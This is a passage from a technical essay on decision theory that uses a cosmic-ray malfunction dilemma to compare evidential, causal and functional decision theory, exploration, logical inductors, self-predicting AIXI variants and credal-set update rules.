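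FDT avoids the oddity by intervening earlier, on the output of the agent's decision function, which a ray may still reverse before it reaches her hand. Setting the output to the $100 is therefore worth 100 − 1,099ε, and setting it to the $1 is worth 1 − 901ε. These are the same values as in the calculation by decisions, but they remain defined when q is zero because she intervenes instead of conditioning.

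Whether we intervene on the act or on the output would matter only if rays were common. Suppose a ray reverses nine decisions in ten. The causal calculation still ranks taking the $100 above taking the $1 by $99. That ranking is correct, but it is of little use to an agent who controls only her decision, because she is most likely to end up with the $100 if she decides on the $1. The calculation by outputs includes the chance of reversal, so it ranks deciding on the $1 above deciding on the $100 by an expected $79.20.

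CDT and FDT agree at realistic ray probabilities, so Carl, the CDT agent, and Fiona, the FDT agent, both take the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares, who named the agents, think Eve's hypothetical scenarios preserve too many correlations and Carl's preserve too few. When someone has accurately predicted his choice, Carl imagines changing it while the prediction stays the same. The cosmic ray gives no grounds for preferring FDT to CDT, because Eve's payment doesn't depend on a prediction.

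Carl also has a better answer to the statistical warning than ignoring it, which is that it contradicts what he knows about himself. Skyrms proves that an agent who knows she will maximise causal expected utility, and knows what she would choose on each piece of evidence she might receive, must already give zero probability to any act that fails his test of ratifiability. Setting rays aside, taking the $1 fails that test, so an agent who knows she follows CDT cannot consistently believe that she almost always takes it.

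All of this assumes the diagram is given. That is reasonable for Alexei at his video game, because his choices enter the game only through the buttons. But an embedded agent has to work out which part of the physical world is its choice. One reader of *Decisions are not about changing the world* made this objection to shminux's method. The reader argued that it is easy to say what would happen under each policy once someone has described the environment as a function from policies to outcomes, but we often don't have such a description of the real world.

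The same reader gave a condition for combining a physical description of an agent with talk of its choices. Let l be the complete physical state of a machine, t(l) the state that physics produces next, and f a translation from physical states into high-level descriptions such as "has decided on the $100". Let T list the descriptions that may follow a given description according to the high-level laws. The two levels are compatible if

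f(t(l)) is in T(f(l)) for every physical state l.

If the high-level law is that a decision always leads to the matching act, one cosmic ray violates it, so T has to allow for malfunctions. It can, but evaluating the options is still a problem, because many physical states translate into "has decided on the $100", and a malfunction may have produced some of them. Setting the decision to the $100 doesn't determine which of these states the machine is in. If the agent weights them by how probable it thought each one was, it is conditioning again.

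### A ray that changes the decision itself

In all the cases so far, the malfunction occurs between the decision and the act. In the following variant, it occurs earlier. This variant was invented to compare the methods and doesn't come from the literature.

An agent must choose between $1 and $100. With probability ε, a ray strikes her circuits while she deliberates and makes her decide the opposite of what she otherwise would have. She feels nothing unusual and carries out her decision. Technicians later find the damage and charge her $1,000. She is nearly certain that her undamaged deliberation would settle on the $1.

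The payoffs are the same as before, and so are the formulas, if q now stands for the probability that undamaged deliberation would settle on the $100. But the decision is now the symptom. The methods compare as follows when q is close to zero and ε is small:

| Method | Ray strikes after the decision | Ray strikes the deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the performed act | $1 | $1 |
| Condition on the decision | $100 | $1 |
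| Jeffrey's ratifiability | Both pass | Only the $100 passes, if harmless slips are possible |
| Skyrms's ratifiability | Only the $100 passes | Only the $100 passes |
| Tickle defence | No help | Helps if she notices the ray's effect before deciding |
| CDT | $100 | $100 |
| FDT | $100 | $100 |

Conditioning on the decision now fails for the same reason that conditioning on the act did. If she decides on the $100, the most likely explanation is a ray, so the decision looks worth about −$900. She could go back a step and evaluate the conclusion that her undamaged deliberation would reach, which restores the values 100 − 1,099ε and 1 − 901ε. But a ray could strike at that step too, and the further back she goes, the less what she evaluates resembles an option she can take. Mullen also thinks that treating options as decisions is not enough when an agent is uncertain about her own decision-making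 abilities, and so construes options as counterfactuals as well.

Jeffrey's test does better here than in the original dilemma. As the case stands, she always does what she decides, so there are no slips to evaluate and the test gives no verdict. Suppose, then, that her hand occasionally slips for ordinary reasons that cost nothing to fix. If she has decided on the $1, she probably has no damage, and a slip into taking the $100 would be pure gain, so the $1 is not ratifiable. If she has decided on the $100, she probably is damaged, but the repair bill is due whatever her hand does, so she may as well take the $100. The test works because slips are harmless, as they are in Newcomb's problem. But it requires her to choose an act that she expects to leave her $900 worse off, because, having decided on the $100, she would expect to be even worse off if she took the $1.

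The tickle defence depends on how the ray works. If it changes the conclusion by giving her a sudden liking for the $100, and she notices this liking before she decides, the case resembles the smoking lesion. She already has evidence of damage and can take the $100 without adding to that evidence. If the ray alters only the last step of her reasoning, she has nothing to notice. In either case she must trust her introspection, which runs on circuits the ray may have damaged.

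CDT still recommends the $100. Intervening on the decision removes the arrow from the ray into the deliberation, so both options carry the same expected bill and the $100 comes out $99 ahead. If the intervention comes earlier in the deliberation, before the ray strikes, the difference is 99 − 198ε dollars. So while rays are rare, the exact point where the agent's choice begins makes almost no difference to this result.

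FDT raises the question of what a damaged agent is computing. Yudkowsky and Soares mention two calculators working out the same sum, one of which might give a wrong answer because a cosmic ray has struck its circuitry. On that model, the struck agent is still computing her usual function but has made an error, so an output of $100 is worth 100 − 1,099ε and an output of $1 is worth 1 − 901ε. But in their treatment of the smoking lesion, the lesion determines *which* function the agent runs. She doesn't know which one she is running, and she compares her options by varying its output while holding the probability of the lesion fixed. A ray could work that way too. With probability 1 − ε the undamaged function determines her action, and with probability ε a different function does, whose output may be anything. Her uncertainty about that other output affects both options equally, so it cancels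 out. An agent running the undamaged function then prefers the $100 by 99(1 − ε), and one running a damaged function, if she still reasoned this way, would prefer it by 99ε, or about a hundredth of a cent.

The two models give the same recommendation when rays are rare, but they can differ when rays are common. Suppose rays strike in nine cases out of ten. An agent who regards the damage as an error in her own function should output the $1, because the error will probably turn it into the $100. An agent who thinks the damage replaces her function with an unrelated one should output the $100, which is worth $9.90 more on average because her output counts in one case in ten. Both could be looking at the same damaged circuit, and FDT can't settle which of them is right without a further account of when two physical processes compute the same function.

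## Which beliefs about one's own behaviour avoid the trap

Eve could instead keep EDT and go on evaluating what her hand does, but change her self-prediction. Any q above the threshold of about 9.1ε would avoid the trap, provided she has some reason for that much doubt.

### Acts with probability zero

If there are no rays and the agent's program is deterministic, the output of the known program on a known input is a logical truth, and ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of one. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an ideal reasoner with access to its own source code should therefore be certain of its act. If it will take the $1, it has to divide by zero to evaluate taking the $100, as in the five-and-ten problem. An agent with limited powers of reasoning can face the same problem if it works out its own act.

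One response is to stop defining conditional probability as a ratio. Karl Popper treated it as basic, and a *Popper function* assigns a number to "A given B" directly, even if B has probability zero. The numbers must still obey a product rule:

P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B)

Let A be a malfunction and B be taking the $100. If B has probability zero, the rule becomes 0 = x × 0, which is true for any x. The agent can therefore think that taking the $100 would be a sure sign of a malfunction, or no sign at all. A Popper function allows the agent to hold either opinion but gives it no reason to prefer one.

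Rays remove even this freedom. When q is zero, Eve takes the $100 only because of a ray, with probability ε, so the rule becomes ε = x × ε and x must be one. Popper functions are more useful for the calculation by decisions, which failed when q was exactly zero. They let Eve say that the probability of a ray given that she *decides* on the $100 is ε, although she is certain she won't decide on it. But she has to supply that number herself, because the usual definition of independence, that the probability of two events together is the product of their separate probabilities, gives 0 = ε × 0 whatever she thinks about rays and decisions. She chooses ε because she knows her decisions don't affect particles from space, and this is causal knowledge.

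Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, fill the gap differently. They study agents that predict their own acts along with everything else and choose by conditioning on the act, as EDT does. To work out what would follow an act that an agent never performs, they mix the true distribution with a small amount of a second one that gives every act some probability, then let that amount shrink to zero. In the limit, the second distribution has no effect on the predictions for acts the agent sometimes performs, but determines the predictions for all the others.

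They apply this to a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Both are certain to cooperate. If the copies always act alike in the second distribution, an agent that considers defecting expects the other to defect too, leaving it with 1 instead of 2, so it cooperates. If the other copy cooperates regardless in the second distribution, the agent expects 3 from defecting, so it defects. The choice therefore depends entirely on the second distribution. For Eve, the method makes no difference when there are rays, because she takes the $100 with probability ε and the second distribution is never used.

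An agent might also try to rely on proofs instead of probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant describe such an agent in the five-and-ten problem. It knows its own code and looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise the $10. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". Suppose S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5. The first half of S is then true, and so is the second, because in logic a conditional with a false "if" part is true. So if S is provable, S is true, and the agent can prove that implication. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, S is then provable, so the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

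Adding some uncertainty often doesn't help. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces this problem can go wrong in the same way within that 95 per cent.

### Taking the $100 on purpose now and then

If Eve has no evidence for doubting what she will do, she can create some doubt through *exploration*, which means deliberately taking each available act with some small probability. Suppose a random device makes her decide against her own preference with probability δ. While she prefers the $1, her self-prediction q equals δ, so δ has to be more than 9.1ε. Once she knows the device is there, she ranks the $100 first, even before the device acts, and q jumps to 1 − δ.

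The device costs her nothing while she prefers the $1, since each exploration then gains her $99. It costs her money afterwards, when it occasionally makes her take the $1. At the lowest rate that works, the cost per choice is the threshold times the gain from the better act:

ε × (bill/gain − 1) × gain = ε × (bill − gain)

In the original dilemma, exploring costs her an average of 0.09 cents per choice. This cost is always slightly less than ε times the bill, which is the amount she expects to lose to cosmic rays anyway. If the bill were $1,000,000, she would have to explore about once in a hundred choices, at an average cost of about $1 per choice.

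Exploring this rarely leaves her estimates inaccurate. Once she prefers the $100, she thinks that taking the $1 would mean a 9.9 per cent chance of a ray, so she values it at −$98 instead of about $1. But the mistake doesn't change her choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe a person who knows she will take $10 and, when asked to imagine taking $5 instead, thinks, "I'd have to be blind!" The prediction is absurd, but she still takes the $10. To estimate the value of taking the $1 to within about a dollar, Eve would have to explore about once in a thousand choices, which would cost her 10 cents per choice on average.

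Exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it will happen. Suppose Eve can see the device before she chooses. On nearly every occasion she sees that it won't interfere, so only a ray could make her take the $100. Her q for that occasion is zero again, and taking the $100 is again worth −$900. Demski and Garrabrant add that if an agent can tell when it is exploring, it may treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about the rest. They suggest making the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

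Even unpredictable exploration can mislead an agent about what would happen if it chose the same act deliberately. Demski and Garrabrant's example is an applicant for a job as a security guard, in a world where everyone explores. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if she could get away with it. If the applicant steals as a random exploration, she may go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted the theft or sees no point in punishing a single anomaly. She would then learn that stealing is profitable. But if she made a policy of stealing, the interviewer would see this and not hire her.

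Eve doesn't have this problem, because no one is judging her character and the $100 is worth the same whether she takes it at random or on purpose. The agent that may overheat, which Soares and Fallenstein discuss, could have it. If working out how to take the $100 heats the agent's circuits, an exploration triggered by a random device may skip that work, and the agent would never discover the risk.

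### Why experience does not correct her

Demski and Garrabrant see a general danger that, without exploration, an agent will avoid an act it wrongly thinks is bad and never get the feedback that would correct the mistake. Eve is in a worse position because the feedback she does get strengthens her belief that taking the $100 goes with a bill. Each time a ray makes her take the money, she has to pay the hospital.

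Meulemans and colleagues prove that experience may do little to constrain an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes. For any environment and any deterministic policies for the agents in it, however foolish, there are beliefs under which each agent's policy is its best response and which its observations will never contradict. For example, an agent might believe that any departure from its habits would be catastrophic. The proof does not show that anyone could reasonably hold such beliefs. Agents with broad priors sometimes try an action to gain information, but Meulemans and colleagues note that this motive is often too weak to overcome a fear of catastrophe.

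Curiosity helps Eve even less than it helps the agent that fears catastrophe. That agent is wrong about the world and would find this out by departing from its habit once. Eve expects to discover that a ray struck her if her hand takes the $100, and that expectation is correct when her hand does take it.

### Slips in game theory

Economists also had to decide what a player should believe about moves that never happen. Suppose a firm is considering entering a market, and the established firm threatens a price war that would hurt both. If the newcomer believes the threat, it stays out, and the established firm loses nothing by making the threat because it never has to start the price war. This is an equilibrium, but it depends on a plan that the established firm would regret carrying out.

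Reinhard Selten's 1975 remedy was to suppose that every player's hand trembles, so that each move carries a small, independent chance of a slip. An equilibrium passes his test if it is the limit of equilibria in games with slips, as the chance of a slip shrinks to zero. In the example, the newcomer now sometimes enters by accident, and the planned price war then costs the established firm money. That firm would do better to plan on sharing the market, so the equilibrium with the threat fails the test.

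In Selten's example, occasional slips remove a bad equilibrium, but in Eve's case they help to sustain one, although she too treats every deviation as a slip. One reason is that entering a market by accident has the same consequences as entering it deliberately, whereas a ray brings a bill that a deliberate choice wouldn't. The more important reason is that Selten's players choose between plans, knowing that they may slip in carrying one out. They use slips to predict what will happen, but don't consider what their own slips would reveal about them. In Eve's position, such a player would compare the two plans as in the calculation by decisions, and only the plan to take the $100 would pass the test.

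### Logical inductors and rare acts

An agent that can't work out all the consequences of its own source code may be unsure what it will do. Garrabrant and colleagues defined logical inductors in 2016 to handle such uncertainty. They treat the probability of a claim such as "this program outputs the $100" as a price between $0 and $1, which changes as the computation proceeds. The main requirement is that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

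This requirement puts little constraint on beliefs about acts that hardly ever happen. Suppose the price of "the agent takes the $100" is $0.00001. The price of "the agent takes the $100 and has not malfunctioned" might be $0.000009 or $0.000001. These differ by less than a thousandth of a cent, but the first makes the conditional probability of a sound agent 90 per cent and the second makes it 10 per cent. A trader who knows the right figure could bet on it, with the bet called off if the agent takes the $1. But if the agent takes the $100 too rarely, the trader's total winnings stay limited, so the requirement doesn't force the price to be right.

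This is why logical inductors behave erratically when conditioned on rare acts. Eve's error is different, because her conditional probability follows correctly from her prior, and she goes wrong every time she relies on it.

Exploration helps here too. An agent that explores on its nth choice with probability 1/n keeps giving traders opportunities, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. The average loss from exploring still approaches zero. But the probability of exploring falls below Eve's threshold after about 110,000 choices. If taking the $100 carried a penalty until then and someone later removed it, the agent would explore too rarely to get out of the trap.

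### Universal priors that include the agent's own acts

AIXI's prior gives more weight to simpler environments. A similar prior over the agent's own acts looks promising because it would give some weight to programs that take the $100, so q could never be exactly zero. Meulemans and colleagues likewise require every act to have positive probability after every history, a condition they call "a grain of uncertainty". A prior meets this condition if it includes even one hypothesis under which everything happens at random.

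To avoid the trap, Eve needs more than a positive probability of deciding on the $100. If her only doubt comes from the random hypothesis, under which she decides on the $100 half the time, she has to give that hypothesis a weight of more than about 18ε, or one in 55,000. Even if she starts at one half, each decision to take the $1 halves the hypothesis's odds, so her q is below the threshold after sixteen such decisions. As before, the habit has to come from somewhere other than EDT.

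Richer priors may only delay this. Meulemans and colleagues cite a standard bound for such priors, under which a predictor's total expected loss never exceeds minus the logarithm of the weight it first gave to the true hypothesis. Suppose Eve always decides on the $1 and at first gave that hypothesis a weight of one in a million. If we ignore the rays themselves, the bound is 13.8, so her q can be above the threshold on at most 1.5 million occasions. A program that made a thousand choices a second would make that many in 25 minutes.

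One kind of hypothesis in such a prior could help her more if she evaluated whole series of acts. Suppose she gives a one-in-a-billion chance to being an agent that *always* decides on the $100. That is far too small to change her view of a single act, but the chance of two independent rays in a row is only one in a trillion. If she supposes that her hand takes the $100 twice in a row, she is a thousand times more likely to be that kind of agent than to have been struck by two rays. Taking the $100 twice is then worth about $198, while taking the $1 twice is worth $2. For a series of n choices, the probability she needs to give this hypothesis is about 9.1εⁿ.

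This works only if her doubt is about a lasting trait. If each decision had its own one-in-a-billion chance of going the other way, two in a row would be even less likely than two rays. The faults also have to be independent. If a single particle could damage her circuits so that they reversed every later decision, a long series of $100s would be good evidence of that damage. Everitt and colleagues have a version of EDT that conditions on a whole policy in this way, but Meulemans and colleagues condition on one act at a time, partly because they find the policy version hard to formalise in their setting.

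Two recent works prove theorems about universal priors of this kind. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study an agent they call joint AIXI, which uses a universal prior to predict its own acts and observations as one sequence. Before predicting what an act will lead to, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the act. Eve reasons the same way when she sees the $100 in her hand and gives more weight to the possibility of a ray.

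Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of the hypotheses it considers, so it isn't one of them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume nothing about how its actions arise and look at the worst case. In their simple test environment, the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same number as its reward. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI's prior assigns to the whole run of matching rewards shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI, which doesn't predict its own actions, learns the pattern.

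The failure arises partly because some programs in the prior stop without producing another symbol, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than one. If we rescale them to add up to one at every step, joint AIXI learns every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, which would include Eve's, but the question is open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce the troublesome sequence of actions, which no program could compute. None of their theorems deals specifically with unlikely actions.

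Meulemans and colleagues include the agent in its own hypotheses about the world. One of their methods uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs with access to the device will probably do. If the prior gives some weight to the actual world, including the agent, the agent's predictions are guaranteed to converge to the truth along the history that occurs. The guarantee doesn't cover acts the agent never performs. In Eve's case, it applies because rays occasionally make her perform the neglected act, and she learns that a hospital bill follows the $100.

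Eve can't learn anything better in their notation, because a "universe" is a probability distribution over performed acts and observations, with no separate entry for decisions. A world in which Eve takes the $100 only when a ray makes her can therefore be the same universe as one in which anyone who takes it pays a $1,000 fine. In the second world, she would be right to take the $1.

They also consider agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on their self-predictions after that. They prove that such an agent may never come to act in the way that is best according to its own beliefs, even with a universal prior that gives some weight to the true world. The proof depends on a suitable choice of environment and of programming language for measuring simplicity, so it doesn't show that the failure is common. But it disproves a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that all but some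 exotic priors would avoid the problem.

### Having no probability for one's own act

The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn went further and held that an agent who is deliberating should have no probabilities for the acts she is choosing between. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. If they are right, Eve shouldn't have a q at all.

One argument for this view concerns bets. On a common account, someone's probability for an event is the price at which she would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Suppose Eve can buy a ticket that pays $1 if she takes the $100. She can make the ticket pay by taking the money, so if she intends to do that, she should be willing to pay almost $1 for it, whatever she believed about herself a moment before. The price reflects whether she intends to make the ticket pay, and there seems to be no separate belief for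 it to measure.

Another of Levi's arguments concerns agents who know that they are rational. If such an agent has worked out which option is best, she is certain she won't take the others. But an act she is certain not to perform is hardly an option, so she has nothing left to choose between. Levi concluded that she must do without this certainty while she deliberates.

Without q, the formula for the probability of a ray given the performed act yields no value, and the trap can't arise. If Eve treats conditional probabilities as basic, she can still say that a ray has probability ε given either decision. She can then make the calculation by decisions and take the $100. This is no longer EDT as Jeffrey understood it, because his framework assigns probabilities to acts as it does to any other proposition.

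Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek, among others, have defended assigning probabilities to one's own acts. One reply to the argument from bets is that offering Eve the ticket gives her a new reason to take the $100. This makes the ticket a poor measure of what she believed before the offer, but doesn't show that she had no belief about what she would do.

Another difficulty is that Eve may have good evidence about herself. A friend who has seen her take the $1 on 110,000 occasions can reasonably predict that she will take it again. Eve has the same record, and it would be strange if she had to ignore it once she began to deliberate. She may also need to predict her later acts, for instance when deciding whether to sign up for a course she might not finish. Levi could allow these predictions as long as she isn't yet deliberating about the later acts, but an agent working out a long plan may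 be predicting its later acts and deliberating about them at the same time.

James Joyce lets the agent keep her probabilities, but argues that if she regards herself as free, her beliefs about her present choice need not match her record, because the choice will make the belief true. Eve may then believe that she will decide on the $100, despite the 110,000 occasions, and EDT will recommend taking it. But if she believed she would take the $1, that belief would come true as well. The obvious reason to prefer the first belief is that it leaves her about $99 richer, and she can't find that reason by conditioning on her act while she still expects to take the $1.

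## Why a set of probabilities is not enough by itself

Joyce lets Eve adopt the better of her two self-confirming beliefs, while Levi would have her adopt neither. She could also keep both as hypotheses without saying how likely each is. Her belief is then a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that represents an opinion too vague for a single distribution. *Imprecise probability* is the branch of statistics and philosophy that works with such sets.

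### Reasons for having more than one prior

A single prior is usually criticised because it doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) discusses bets on a coin of unknown bias. A Bayesian might give heads a probability of one half before seeing any tosses, and the same probability after ten thousand tosses of which half were heads, even though she now knows much more about the coin. A credal set could start with every probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and shrink towards one half as the tosses come in.

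A single prior also can't be neutral about everything. Someone who treats each of ten tosses as an independent even chance is already 99.9 per cent sure that at least one will land heads. In *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, Bradley discusses practical decisions, such as designing flood defences without knowing how often floods will come. He thinks precise probabilities can lead planners to optimise for figures the evidence doesn't support.

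Eve's evidence about herself has a similar gap. Even her source code may be consistent with either decision, and it doesn't give probabilities for them, so she would have to invent any exact value of q.

A credal set needs a rule for choosing. The *lower expectation* of an option is its expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set:

lower expectation of X = the minimum, over every P in the set, of the expected value of X under P

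The *maxmin rule* is to choose the option with the highest lower expectation. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived it from axioms about preference in 1989. Part of the motive was Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem, which *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) cites as evidence against models with a single prior. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet that pays $100 on red to one that pays $100 on black, but prefer the same bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No single prior supports both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite. The maxmin rule supports both, because the lowest expected value is $33 for red and $0 for black, but $67 for "black or yellow" and $33 for "red or yellow".

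### Two hypotheses about Eve

Let P1 be the hypothesis that Eve decides on the $1 and takes the $100 only if a ray makes her. Let P2 be the hypothesis that she decides on the $100 and takes the $1 only if a ray makes her.

| Hypothesis | She takes the $100 | She takes the $1 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Probability ε, always a ray: −$900 | Probability 1 − ε, no ray: $1 |
| P2 | Probability 1 − ε, no ray: $100 | Probability ε, always a ray: −$999 |

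The obvious way to update a credal set is to condition every member on the event and keep all the results, which the statistician Peter Walley called the *generalised Bayes rule*. The calculations below apply it to Eve and are the author's own, not taken from the literature. If she supposes she takes the $100, her expected payoff is −$900 under P1 and $100 under P2, so the lower expectation is −$900. If she supposes she takes the $1, her expected payoff is $1 under P1 and −$999 under P2, so the lower expectation is −$999. She takes the $100 because its lower expectation is higher.

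This is the right choice, but she makes it only because the two hospital bills are equal. Each worst case includes a $1,000 bill, so the bills cancel and only the $99 difference between the two sums remains. If the hospital charged only $500 when a ray had made her take the $1, the worst cases would be −$900 for taking the $100 and −$499 for taking the $1, and the rule would select the $1.

The cheaper bill should have made no such difference. If anything, it favours the $100, because a ray makes her take the $1 only when she has decided on the $100. In the calculation by decisions, the cheaper bill adds 500ε to the value of deciding on the $100 and nothing to the value of deciding on the $1. Yet the generalised Bayes rule now counts against deciding on the $100, even though that was already the better decision and the change slightly improves it.

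In general, the rule selects the $100 only if the bill that goes with taking it exceeds the other bill by less than $99. This condition does not depend on the probability of a ray, so Eve would make the same choice even if rays struck once in the lifetime of the universe. With a single prior, the rarity of rays at least narrowed the range of self-predictions that caused trouble.

Adding hypotheses between P1 and P2 doesn't help while those two remain in the set, because the worst cases still come from them. With the cheaper bill, Eve takes the $100 only if she leaves out every hypothesis on which her chance of deciding to take it is below about two thirds of ε. That would exclude P1, which is the natural hypothesis for a deterministic program that settles on the $1, and she adopted a credal set so that she wouldn't have to rule P1 out.

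### What separate conditioning throws away

Before the update, P1 gave taking the $100 a probability of one in a million, and P2 made it almost certain. To condition on that act, Eve keeps only the part of each distribution in which she takes the $100 and divides it by the probability that distribution gave the act. This multiplies the remaining part of P1 by a million and leaves P2 almost unchanged. Both now add up to one, and the set no longer shows that the act was almost impossible under P1.

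In an ordinary Bayesian mixture, the weights keep that record. If Eve had given each hypothesis a weight of one half, supposing that she takes the $100 would reduce P1's weight to one in a million. A credal set has no weights, so the record is lost when each distribution is updated separately. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) gives this loss as one of two reasons not to update that way. The infra-Bayesian remedy begins by keeping the measures on their original scale.

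Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, have an example with the same structure and no cosmic rays. There are two distributions over a signal and a result. Under one, the signal is green with probability 1 − ε, and a green signal means success with probability 1 − ε. Under the other, both of those probabilities are ε. If the choice between the distributions was fixed in advance, anyone who sees green should be almost certain that the first is correct, and should expect success. An agent that conditions both distributions and keeps both has no idea what to expect. (The colours are added here. Grünwald and Halpern use zeros and ones.)

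### Plans that an observation overturns

The other reason adamShimi gives is *dynamic inconsistency*, which means that the agent's best plan before an observation may differ from what it thinks best afterwards, even though it foresaw the observation. An example adapted from Grünwald and Halpern, with money as the payoff, shows how this happens. A machine prints a 1 with probability two thirds and a 0 otherwise. The agent wins $30 if she guesses the number correctly. Before guessing, she sees a light that is either on or off, but she knows nothing about how the light is related to the number.

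Her best plan beforehand is to ignore the light and guess 1, which is worth $20 under every distribution in her set. Suppose the light then comes on. Under some distribution in her set, the number is always 0 when the light is on, so guessing 1 is worth nothing in the worst case. Guessing 0 is also worth nothing in the worst case, but tossing a coin to decide is worth $15, so she tosses one. She would do the same if the light stayed off. She knew all this in advance, so she would have paid up to $5 beforehand for someone to cover the light.

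The number is 1 two thirds of the time overall, so no single distribution makes guessing 1 worthless in both cases. But after the update, she takes the worst case for "on" from one member of the set, and she would have taken the worst case for "off" from another.

The same example shows *dilation*, in which an observation makes a belief less precise. Her probability was exactly two thirds before she saw the light, and now she can't rule out any probability from zero to one. In Walley's standard case, someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way, so the two might always match or always differ. The probability of heads on the second toss is one half until the first toss lands, and then it could be anywhere from zero to one.

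Eve's dilemma is a case of dilation. Both P1 and P2 give a ray a probability of exactly ε. Conditional on her taking the $100, P1 gives a ray probability one, and conditional on her taking the $1, probability zero. P2 does the reverse. Supposing either act therefore turns a precise, tiny risk into a complete unknown, which the maxmin rule then treats as a certainty. Before acting, she would pay at most a tenth of a cent to insure against the $1,000 bill. After seeing which sum she had taken, but before learning whether a ray had struck, she would pay up to $1,000 for the same policy.

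The statistician Thomas Augustin gives a more general result in a paper in *ISIPTA ’03* (2003), edited by Bernard, Seidenfeld and Zaffalon. With a single prior, an agent can find the best overall plan by choosing the best response to each observation separately. Augustin shows that this no longer holds for a credal set under the maxmin rule, where a plan built from separate responses may be worse than the best plan.

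His simplest counterexample is an agent that starts in total ignorance. Suppose a medical test is right nine times in ten, and a doctor's credal set contains every prior for the disease strictly between zero and one. Whatever the test shows, the updated set still runs from almost zero to almost one, so the doctor ignores the result, tosses a coin and is right half the time. A doctor who always believed the test would be right nine times in ten, whichever prior in the set was correct. Augustin explains that a maxmin agent is in effect playing against an opponent who picks the prior, and solving such a game one observation at a time doesn't generally find the best strategy.

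In these examples, the observation comes from outside, and the agent uses it to compare several options. Eve supposes a different event for each option and then compares the results. Her error can be larger because she rescales each hypothesis's probabilities by one factor when she evaluates the $100 and by a very different factor when she evaluates the $1.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's update

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a different update in 1993. In Pires's account, an agent who has to compare two options after learning that an event has happened imagines that either option would have given her the best possible prize if the event had not happened. She then compares the two resulting gambles using her original credal set, without conditioning any of its members. Gilboa and Schmeidler consider this suitably pessimistic because it treats the event as a disappointment.

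This is the same as *maximum-likelihood updating* for agents whose preferences can be described equally well by a credal set or by a single non-additive probability. Under that rule, the agent keeps only the members of the set that gave the event the highest probability, and conditions them on the event. A probability is non-additive if the probabilities of mutually exclusive events need not add up to the probability that one of them happens.

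Maximum-likelihood updating solves the problem of the bills, because each bill belongs to a hypothesis that Eve drops. If she supposes that she takes the $100, she keeps P2 and expects $100, and if she supposes that she takes the $1, she keeps P1 and expects $1. She also chooses the $100 if she is credited with the best prize, $100, wherever she doesn't perform the act in question. Taking the $100 is then worth $99.999 in the worst case and taking the $1 about $1.0001, whether the second bill is $1,000 or $500.

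Vanessa Kosoy credits Gilboa and Schmeidler with the correct update rule and says the infra-Bayesian rule is equivalent. She thinks that she and Appel contributed mainly by combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory. However, Gilboa and Schmeidler meant their rule for comparing options after a single event, and Eve uses it to compare two events. In Eve's comparison, the prize she assigns to the excluded cases can itself affect the answer.

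Keeping only the hypothesis that gave the event the highest probability may seem drastic, since a hypothesis that made the event 79 per cent probable would be discarded if another made it 80 per cent probable. Hill (2022) offers a general rule that includes both this method and the generalised Bayes rule as special cases, so an agent needn't adopt either extreme. For instance, she might keep every hypothesis that gave the event at least some fixed fraction of the highest probability. For Eve, any fraction above about one in a million excludes P1 when she considers the $100. But if P1 is her only hypothesis, no rule of this kind can drop it, and she faces the original problem again.

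A better update rule doesn't remove every drawback of credal sets either. Radzvilas and colleagues simulated players who watched tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and could bet on every fifth toss, over a thousand rounds. Earlier work had found that players with wide credal sets learned more slowly and bet less well than a Bayesian with a flat prior. Dempster–Shafer updating, which Pires links to the maximum-likelihood rule, always gives bounds at least as tight as conditioning every member of the set, but it didn't remove this disadvantage.

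### Replies in defence of the generalised Bayes rule

Walley derived the rule from general requirements of coherence, and Augustin accepts that this is a strong justification. He leaves open whether one should judge an inference by the observation actually made or by how the whole plan performs across all possible observations. He says only that the answer affects the result with a set of priors, but not with a single prior.

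Grünwald and Halpern argue that the apparent inconsistency comes from confusing two games against a bookmaker who picks a distribution from the set. If he has to pick before the light comes on, the agent should follow her advance plan even after she sees the light. If he can pick after seeing the light, she should condition every distribution in the set, and should have planned to do so from the start. In this second game, the light helps the bookmaker more than it helps her, so she would pay to have it covered. This distinction removes the contradiction, but it doesn't support conditioning in Eve's case. Whether P1 or P2 is true depends on what Eve decided before her hand moved, so no opponent could choose between them after seeing her act.

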